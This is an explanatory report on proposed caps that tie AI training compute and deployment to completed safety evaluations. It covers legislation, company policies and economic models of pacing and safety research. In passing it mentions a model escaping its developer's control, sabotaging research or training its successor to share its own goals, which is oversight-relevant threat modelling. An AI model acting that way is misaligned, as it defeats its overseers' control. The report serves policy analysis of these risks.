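# Caps on AI scaling and deployment tied to completed safety evaluations

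## What a cap tied to safety evaluations is

A cap tied to safety evaluations is a rule that stops an AI developer from growing past a stated limit until it has finished specified safety tests. When the tests are complete, the limit rises. The limit can apply to the size of the models the developer trains, how fast that size increases, or how many AI systems are deployed. A government could impose such a rule by law, or companies could agree on one among themselves. American regulators have imposed caps of this general form outside AI, on Boeing's aircraft production and Wells Fargo's total assets. The idea of using them for AI dates back to 2023, and in late 2026 senior figures at two leading developers and three members of Congress put forward proposals that resemble it.

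### Training, compute and tests

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of text or other data (a "token", roughly a short word or part of one), and software adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as building a predictor from a very large body of data, and regards most other techniques as ways to harness the resulting intelligence. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Limiting training restrains how capable the next model can be, while limiting inference restrains how much work existing models do, either for customers or inside the company itself (internal deployment).

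Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). For a standard network a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens,

so a model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need roughly 8,000 years for that; 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

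Raw compute is an imperfect guide to capability because methods improve. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the raw count by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If a developer's methods have become three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26, because it produces about as capable a model as 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have produced at the reference date. The correction may be large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a staff member of the testing organisation METR, speaking personally, who thinks efficiency gains make up a very large part of the current acceleration in AI research.

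A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers might ask it to break into a computer network, or measure how much further novices get with a biology protocol when the model helps them. Twelve companies had published policies on such testing by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them and finds that the most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Most of the policies set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. A poor score does not prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since testers with better prompts or tools might get more out of it. Seven of the twelve companies say in their policies that they intend to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

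Evaluations can stand alone or serve as evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The paper sketches an illustrative case for a model of one trillion weights and 10^26 FLOP, open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10^-7. The supporting argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried, and the evidence consists of test results, expert consultation and reports from outside attackers. The case leaves a margin for better prompting and some further training, and expires once the model outgrows that margin, at which point the developer has to write a new one.

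### The four parts of a cap

Suppose that a developer's largest model so far took 10^26 FLOP to train. A national regulator now allows the developer to train models of up to 4 × 10^26 FLOP each, but nothing larger until it has finished three named evaluations on a model of the new size. The evaluations cover biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. This hypothetical example has the four parts that any cap needs.

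One part of the cap is the quantity it limits, here the training compute of any single model. The developer could still train ten models at 4 × 10^26 FLOP each and run all of them on every chip it owns without coming near the limit.

The limit is four times the size of the previous largest model. This increase, called a step, is the most the developer may scale up before the next evaluation is due. If every step were fourfold, the limit would rise to 1.6 × 10^27 after the first round of evaluations and to 6.4 × 10^27 after the second, and the three steps together would multiply the starting point by 64.

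The release condition is what someone must finish or show before the limit rises. In the example, this is the three evaluations. The last part is the enforcer, which checks the compute records and can punish a breach. The enforcer in the example is a regulator, though a group of companies could try to police one another.

Such a cap delays a developer only when the evaluations take longer than the preparations for its next, larger run. If the preparations take eight months and the evaluations take six weeks, the developer can finish the evaluations before it is ready to start the run, so the cap causes no delay. When the developer does have to wait, the wait is called a hold, a period in which scaling or release stops while evaluations or safety work are done.

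### Bans, pauses, licences and reporting thresholds

A cap tied to safety evaluations allows growth up to a limit from the first day and sets out which evaluations must be completed before growth can go further. A permanent ban has a limit but no condition for lifting it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. An open-ended pause may end, but it stops growth at once and sets no test that would allow growth to restart.

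Licences are easier to confuse with caps, because they too can depend on evaluations. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff, would require approval before an advanced model could be released, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Such approval covers the release of one particular model, and need not stop the developer from training a model a hundred times larger in the meantime. A government could sensibly want a cap on training compute as well as licences, since the cap alone would not stop the release of a small but dangerous model.

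A threshold that only triggers reporting does not limit scaling or deployment. New York's new law requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register by 1 January, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). A company that passes the revenue threshold takes on these duties but can keep growing. A statute can likewise include a compute threshold and still permit models of any size.

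### Completed or passed

"Until the evaluations are finished" can mean until they are completed or until they are passed. An evaluation is *completed* when the testers have run it to the agreed standard and submitted the results, whatever they are. It is *passed* when the results meet a threshold set beforehand or a reviewer judges them good enough.

Suppose the invented developer runs its biological-weapons evaluation and finds that the model gives novices serious help. If the release condition requires only completing the evaluation, the cap still rises to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If it requires passing, the cap stays at 4 × 10^26 FLOP until the developer has better safeguards and can show that they work.

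Requiring only that evaluations be completed is a weak condition on its own, but it does guarantee that nobody builds the next size up before someone has examined the current one. It also gives a regulator with other powers, such as blocking a release, results to act on in time. And it avoids the difficult argument over where to set the pass mark. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, so a strict pass condition could become an indefinite stop without anyone having decided on one. But they also insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, and that testing a system with the best available techniques is not enough. A regulator who asks for an adequate safety case is therefore asking for a pass, even if the rule only requires "completing" one.

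Some proposals would let a developer deploy a model without a completed review. The American AI Security Act, a House bill, would have the National Security Agency review certain models for 30 days before deployment, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill permits deployment if the government misses its deadline. This protects companies from a slow or understaffed agency, but it makes the models that take longest to understand the most likely to be deployed without a completed review. A cap with the same clause would rise whenever the government missed its deadline, even if the safety evaluation was unfinished.

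### From METR's proposal to "pacing"

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, brought the link between scaling and evaluations into company policy. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, in which it urged developers to "gate scaling on concrete evaluations". A developer would state what level of dangerous capabilities its current protections could handle, test its models regularly, and pause if a model exceeded that level before the protections had improved. METR used "scaling" to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as well as bigger training runs. It hoped the plan would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only where tests found danger.

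Under METR's scheme, a developer stops scaling only if tests find danger and its protections are inadequate, whereas a cap stops it at a quantitative limit even if nobody suspects danger. The difference matters most where the tests are poor, and METR warned that evaluators might not be able to build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. METR also allowed that a developer might continue scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, provided it said openly that continuing was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

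Companies quickly took up the proposal, beginning with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. By December 2025, eight of the twelve policies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included conditions for halting development, and nine included conditions for halting deployment. Each company writes its own conditions and promises to follow them.

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers (those whose models are among the most capable at the time) signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the phrase to mean regulating when developers, in one country or internationally, build AIs above a chosen level of capability. A cap is one possible means to that goal.

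On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed something close to a cap. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. (Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts the next token on average, so lower is better.) Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage that gives an example of such a milestone, a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written-out reasoning. The proposal therefore has a quantity to cap and the outline of a release condition, though the condition is a research result, which is much harder to schedule than an evaluation. Pachocki gave neither the size of the first limit nor a starting date, as Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's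 chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, and the only apparent enforcers are the developers who would make the promise.

Eight days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams, it includes mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models, which is a pass condition. It also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. A waiting period ends on a fixed date regardless of what has been tested, so it would serve as a release condition only if combined with the thresholds.

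### Whether any jurisdiction has enacted one

As of early December 2026, no US state or federal law appears to impose a cap of this kind on AI. This finding rests mainly on American sources, and the laws of China, the United Kingdom and other countries have not been checked for such a cap.

Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models before release, and MeriTalk reports that it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. These tiers resemble METR's thresholds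 more than a limit on growth.

One compute limit has legal force, but it serves a different purpose. An American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Officials will review applications case by case, with no stated factors for their decisions. The rule defines what is measured, sets a threshold and has an enforcer, but completing a safety evaluation would not raise the threshold.

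The nearest thing to a cap in American legislation is a passage in the draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. It would let CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development, as Hashim and colleagues quote it. The wording suggests the companies might propose the bounds themselves. Hashim and colleagues mention no evaluation that would raise a bound once completed, although the draft separately puts government evaluators inside the companies to test models before deployment. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), covers safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers but does not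 mention growth bounds. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

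## Whether slowing down buys safety

A cap that delays a developer makes customers wait longer for better models and gives rivals time to catch up. The delay is worthwhile only if something useful happens during it. Testers might discover that a system is dangerous before the developer builds more of it, or researchers might make the next system less dangerous. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) is mainly about what people learn by slowing down, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is mainly about the safety research that a delay leaves time for. Both papers are economic theory, so they can show what would have to be true for a cap to work, but not whether it is true of AI.

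### Learning before growing

People can learn about a technology by scaling it up or by letting time pass, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call learning by doing and learning by waiting. Scaling up is risky because, in their model, nobody can undo an increase in scale, but waiting delays the benefits.

A small example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A firm can run up to two units of an AI system in each of two periods, and cannot switch off a unit once it is running. Each unit brings society a gain of 1 per period if the system is safe and a loss of 3 if it is dangerous. The chance of danger is 20%, and running one unit for one period reveals the truth. Before anyone knows the truth, one unit is worth on average

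0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per period.

Running two units in both periods is therefore worth 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the firm starts with one unit and adds the second only if the system proves safe, the total is

0.2 + 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.2.

The last term is the loss from the first unit, which keeps running even if it turns out to be dangerous. Starting small is still better for society because it avoids running a second dangerous unit.

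Now suppose the firm bears only 1 of the loss of 3, and other people bear the rest. A unit of unknown safety is then worth 0.6 per period to the firm, and the firm ranks the plans differently.

| Plan | Worth to society | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Two units from the start | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| One unit, then two if it proves safe | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Nothing, then two untested units | 0.4 | 1.2 |

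Without a rule, the firm rushes, but a cap of one unit in the first period makes it start small, which increases the benefit to society by 0.4. A total ban in the first period would be worse than no rule, because people learn only when something is running.

In this example, the cap only has to require the firm to complete the evaluation, not pass it. Once the firm knows that its system is dangerous, it has its own reason to stop, because it would lose 1 on a second unit. If dangerous units were profitable, the firm would add the second one whatever the evaluation found, and the regulator would need to require a passing result.

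The result also depends on a good evaluation. Suppose that the evaluation catches a dangerous system with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, and that the firm doubles whenever the evaluation finds nothing. Starting small is then worth 0.6 + 0.6*d* to society, while starting with two units is worth 0.8, so society does better with two units if the evaluation catches fewer than a third of dangerous systems. If it catches none, the delay only postpones the benefits.

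### The case for an adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a technology that is either safe or dangerous. A single firm chooses among many possible scales in each of many periods, and a regulator can observe the scale and cap it. The firm knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does, and possibly far more. It also gives harm less weight relative to gains than society does, either because other people bear some of the harm or because the firm keeps an outsized share of the gains.

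The proposed policy, an adaptive speed limit, caps how far the firm may scale in each period. The firm pays nothing below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has, and adjusts the cap as that information changes.

Their first theorem is that no other scheme of taxes, subsidies and limits in the model gives society a better worst-case guarantee, across everything the firm might privately learn and every set of interests of the kind just described. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than to choose the path itself. A firm that knows more may go slower than the cap. But it worries less about harm than society does, so whenever it holds back, a regulator with the same knowledge would also have wanted it to. Society therefore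 does at least as well as it would if the firm went up to the cap.

The second theorem is about whether a regulator would stick to its policy. The regulator might announce a schedule of charges and later want to drop it, for instance because it has since ruled out the situations the schedule guarded against. A firm that expects this may speed up or hold back to influence the new rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never has reason to replace it with a better one. They prove that, if there are finitely many possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best guarantee against both the firm's private knowledge and its interests. A fixed waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's outline, would not be time-consistent, because the regulator would want to end the wait if convincing evidence of safety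 arrived on day ten.

These theorems support caps that respond to evidence, but they don't determine how tight a cap on AI should be today. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. They leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. Their model has only one firm, so no rival can overtake it while it waits, and represents scale as a single number that the regulator can observe directly.

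The regulator's own expertise matters a lot when a cap is tied to safety evaluations. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) found that such a cap should move only when the regulator's beliefs change. A developer's private confidence that its AI model is safe is no reason to raise the cap. A completed evaluation can provide a reason, provided that someone at the regulator can interpret it. Otherwise the regulator learns nothing from the evaluation, and the paper's model gives no justification for raising the cap.

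### A cap or a tax

A government could instead tax scaling and let developers decide how much to do. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) is the standard account of when a limit works better than a tax. If the regulator knew every cost and benefit, either could produce the same result. Under uncertainty, a limit fixes the amount however much compliance costs, while a tax fixes the price and lets firms choose the amount. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is wasteful because some could do it more cheaply than others. Offering a price is still worse because it might bring too few planes, which would be disastrous.

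Kaplow and Shavell (2002) summarise the general rule in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*. A limit is better if the harm from each additional unit rises more steeply than the cost of avoiding that unit, and a tax is better in the opposite case. A tax is better for climate change, where Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimate that a price on greenhouse gases yields several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. The danger from AI might instead rise sharply around some level of capability, such as the point at which a model could escape its developer's control. That would favour a cap, but nobody knows whether the danger does rise this way, or at what level.

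A regulator also has to set a tax that suits firms it does not know well. Suppose the two-period example included a flat tax on every unit in every period. The original firm would start with one unit if the tax were between 0.33 and 0.71, and build nothing if it were higher. A second firm expects to earn 2 per unit from a safe system, twice as much as the first, and bears the same loss of 1 from a dangerous one. It would rush unless the tax were above 1. No flat tax would therefore get both firms to start small, but a cap of one unit would.

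Kaplow and Shavell would answer that the problem is the flat rate. They propose a tax equal to the expected harm at each scale, which can rise as steeply as the harm does. In the example, the first firm would pay 0.4 per unit in the first period, the average harm it imposes on others. In the second period it would pay 2 per unit if the system had proved dangerous, and nothing if it had proved safe. Its profits from the first two plans in the table would then be 0.8 and 1.2, equal to the plans' value to society, and it would start small without any cap. On this view, a cap is a crude tax, zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. They add that their tax requires less information, because the regulator needs to know only the expected harm, not the firm's costs.

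This is a serious objection, though it does not contradict the theorems about speed limits. Kaplow and Shavell look for the policy that does best on average, while Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the one that does best in the worst case. Kaplow and Shavell also focus on private information about costs, which they usually expect to be unrelated to harm, whereas an AI developer's private information may well be about the harm. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a suitably adjusted tax would still do best on average if costs and harm were related.

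A poorly chosen tax, such as a simple linear tax on research, can lead to losses with no upper bound in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a firm that grows a little more hopeful each time no disaster happens, always just enough to continue, while society, with the same beliefs, would prefer to stop. A hard limit stops the firm however hopeful it becomes. Where a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, that is a good reason to prefer a cap, even if a well-designed tax would work better on average.

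### Safety research against a deadline

In the example above, a dangerous system stays dangerous, and the delay only reveals that it is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a version in which a dangerous technology can become safe as institutions and technical fixes catch up, and find that an adaptive speed limit is still best. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether institutions and fixes could catch up fast enough.

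Gan's regulator wants to make two promises. The first is a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control over AI) given that none has happened yet. The second is a development deadline, under which no level of capability arrives more than a year later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

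Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Gan divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up with every month that the model runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable model, and the total depends on how far capability advances and not on how fast. Safety knowledge, written *S*, reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

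Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard. Without new safety knowledge, spreading the same progress over more months leaves the total step hazard unchanged, but the state hazard grows because the lab spends longer at each level. For slowing down to reduce risk, safety research has to more than offset that growth.

The numerical scenario covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the scenario's main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the same group, includes a monthly risk limit like this one among its options for pacing.

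Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month (a rate, so it can exceed 1). That is about 57 times the ceiling of 0.049, so the lab has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If it devotes all its compute to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, 18 that development would have taken anyway and 12 more that the deadline allows.

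Whether 30 months is enough depends on how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take more than 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Meeting both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity. A regulator that cannot rule out a lower figure has to give up the ceiling or the deadline, or find a way to make the final model less dangerous.

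Meeting that minimum is not enough, because the lab also has to develop its models. Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first year, the lab devotes all its compute to safety research and does not advance its models. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, but a year late. After that first year, its total compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving seven-eighths for safety research.

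Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not settle whether any policy would work. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe under learn-then-replay is 8%. At the full assumed productivity, it is 2%, compared with 75% for a lab at full speed. The policy is hard on customers, who receive no service for 30 months.

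All these figures rest on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan infers the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's view that a regime of safety cases would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan converts that view into a rate of learning by assuming that the regime is equivalent to a one-year pause at the start. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with much lower median estimates of the risk, 5 to 10%, and notes that the 57% and 69% thresholds would not change if the regulator tightened the ceiling in proportion.

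Learn-then-replay also relies on early safety research still working on later, much stronger models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless along the way, the policy would break the ceiling unless productivity were about 7% higher than assumed.

### When a hold produces nothing

Gan also considers the case where safety research achieves nothing. If a lab then gives a smaller share of its compute to capability research, it spends longer at every level of capability, and the probability of catastrophe rises. In the scenario, cutting the share from 50% to 7.7% adds 5.4 percentage points to that probability. In this model, a cap that steadily slowed development would do harm if no useful safety work took place in the meantime.

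The effect of a complete stop depends on when it begins. The lab's compute keeps growing while it waits, so after it resumes it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. A year-long pause at the very start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything during it. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the AI model that keeps running is already dangerous by then. The benefit of the early pause rests on Gan's assumption that moving quickly between levels creates no extra step hazard. People who worry about an overhang, the sudden jump that stockpiled chips could allow after a pause, expect that it would. If they are right, even an early pause could increase the risk.

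The risk ceiling can fail too. Gan simulates a lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling and then moves the freed compute into safety research. At the assumed productivity of safety research, this lab reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to only about 65%, because it acts late and then spends many months close to the maximum permitted hazard. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the full-speed risk is still 75%, the lab falls 52 months behind and the probability rises to 95%, because even a low monthly risk can add up to a high total over several years.

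The timing of a pause therefore matters as well as its length. In the main scenario, the best time for a year-long pause is at the start, when the current model is least dangerous and nearly all the danger lies ahead. The best time moves to about month nine if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early is lost. Waiting is also risky, because a lab may cross the ceiling before the pause begins.

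The lab's use of its chips during the pause makes an even larger difference. In the scenario, a year-long pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 55 percentage points if the lab moves its capability-research compute into safety research. It lowers the probability by only about 12 points if all the compute goes to serving customers, even when the pause comes at the best date. A cap on training compute would allow the lab to use its compute in either way.

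## Choosing what to limit in AI development

A regulator that wants a slowdown to produce safety research has to limit more than the size of training runs. It could limit the share of a company's chips used for capability research, the models the company uses as research assistants, the capability of its models, or the risk its activities create. The regulator cares about risk, which nobody can count. Compute is easy to count, but Anthony Aguirre writes in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that it is only "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk".

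### Training compute per model

Three proposals would forbid using more than a fixed number of FLOP to train any model. Their purpose is to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) until someone can build it safely.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a limit of 10^24 FLOP for training a model, which Miotti describes as about the size of ChatGPT. Only a new international laboratory could train anything larger. Companies would also face a lower "danger threshold", for which Miotti gives no figure. Before training a model between the two thresholds, a developer would have to persuade a regulator that the extinction risk was acceptably low. Miotti admits that experts do not yet know how to show this.

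Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a worldwide halt. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Models that existed before the treaty could receive at most another 10^23 FLOP of training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, so the leading developers could not scale up their training runs.

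Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, more than any model had used when he wrote in 2025. He also limits how fast a system may run, to 10^20 FLOP per second, because the most capable systems need a lot of compute for inference as well as training. A system running at that rate would take nearly four months to perform 10^27 operations. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP.

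The thousandfold gap reflects how little anyone knows about what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and set their limit low because of it. They would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer can, however, estimate the training FLOP in advance, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips, their speed and how long they run.

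A fixed compute limit gets looser every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years after the treaty began would be about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The draft treaty therefore also bans research into better training methods, which is much more intrusive than limiting chips.

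A regulator could instead keep lowering the compute limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests using a broad set of capability tests to decide when. If a model matched the best earlier results with 40% of the compute, the regulator could cut the limit to 40% of its old value, which amounts to capping effective compute. The paper argues against using test results as the limit itself, because tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones.

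Even a well-adjusted limit of this kind would let a company run thousands of copies of a permitted model as AI researchers and save their discoveries until the limit rises.

### How a company divides its compute

The AI Futures Project has proposed limits that would cover this internal work. In July 2026 the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan relied on international coordination, so in August Lifland and colleagues published four options that the American government could impose alone. They spent less than a week on the options and called them tentative. They would start with the easiest and move towards options that are harder to run but better if run well.

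The easiest limit is a temporary halt, during which companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would leave any spare chips idle. Frontier training would stop, even for models a company meant to keep for itself, and auditors would only have to confirm that no chips were training or improving a model.

Lifland and colleagues regard the halt as a stopgap, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. Companies could generate training data in advance, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A strict halt also leaves no compute for safety research, which is a large loss if Gan is right that a pause does far more good when the freed compute goes into safety work. Lifland and colleagues would like to allow such work, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from capability research.

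Their next option replaces the halt with two minimum shares of compute. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, and the speed of that research is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses. Cutting the share from 50% to 5% would therefore slow capability research to about 32% of full speed. Lifland and colleagues expect some of the safety research to help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which would bring the speed to about 45%.

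These floors are shares of a growing total. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 5% of its compute after 20 months will equal 50% of its compute at the start. Floors therefore slow capability research but do not cap it. To cap it, a regulator would have to limit the absolute amount of research compute or keep raising the floors.

The auditors' job is also harder than under a halt. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates tracking compute use as moderately to highly feasible, since companies probably keep careful records to control costs and plan their data centres. The main difficulty is categorising the uses. For example, an experiment that makes a model more reliable could be safety research, capability research or both.

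Lifland and colleagues try to avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from anything they run on their safety compute, with auditors checking that they do. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But if the publication rules were too strict, companies might keep their best code and methods out of safety experiments, and would then learn less from the research about their real models. Lifland and colleagues are unsure how strict the rules should be. They suggest starting with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went into capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

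A 70% customer floor would be a drastic change for at least one company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that at least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to the lab's 2026 accounts. Customers therefore received at most 27%, and the company would have to move at least 43% of its compute spending to them. Anthropic has told investors in a filing, which Gan cites, that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available, so customers might well use the extra capacity. It also warned in the filing that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and chips and networks built for training could be an example.

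Lifland and colleagues object to constant floors mainly because most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. They would prefer to have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the models could help more with safety research.

### The models that do AI research

A limit on the models used for research would shift more of the delay to that later period. Under the AI Futures Project's third option, proposed as an alternative to the floors, companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. In October, a company's researchers could use a model that finished training in January, but not a much better one from June, even if customers had been using the June model all summer.

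The rule weakens a feedback loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Compared with the floors, it allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. It has the greatest effect if AI research accelerates sharply, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the best. If progress stays gradual, the old model is nearly as good and the rule imposes little burden. Lifland and colleagues hope this would make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen. The rule would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

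An auditor can easily check a model's age, but it is harder to decide whether a task counts as AI research. For example, a model might fix a bug in software that the company uses both to serve customers and to run experiments. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to classify such tasks with some practice. Their preferred rule would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but they would drop the exemptions if these made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Without the exemptions, a company might have to study a new model with tools nine months behind it.

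Like other slowdowns, a lag can backfire if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, a long lag then raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours faster innovation, would limit research activities more selectively. In August 2026 it proposed identifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Above a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff into services for customers or safety work. Research below the threshold could continue at full speed, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP leaves open which activities to include and whether to define them by speed or by the capability they develop, and an auditor would need to know both.

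### Measured capability

A capability limit would account for better methods, because they raise a model's score even when it uses little compute. Lifland and colleagues suggest a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The government could forbid companies from using any model above a certain score for AI research, or tighten the compute floors if scores were rising too fast. Auditors would need to test internal models as well as public ones, ideally with some questions the companies had never seen.

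Testers can score a model only once it exists, so a limit on the score can stop a company from using or releasing the model but cannot reliably stop the company from creating it. Once the model exists, somebody might steal it, and it might already have misbehaved during training. The perplexity limits that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed would partly avoid this problem, because a developer can measure perplexity during a training run and stop the run if it reaches the limit. However, perplexity doesn't show which dangerous tasks a model can perform.

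A general index has a similar weakness, because a model could become much better at designing viruses while its average score barely changed. Lifland and colleagues suggest focusing the index on risky capabilities such as automating AI research. That would make it a closer measure of danger, but its designers would need to know in advance which capabilities matter.

### Assessed risk

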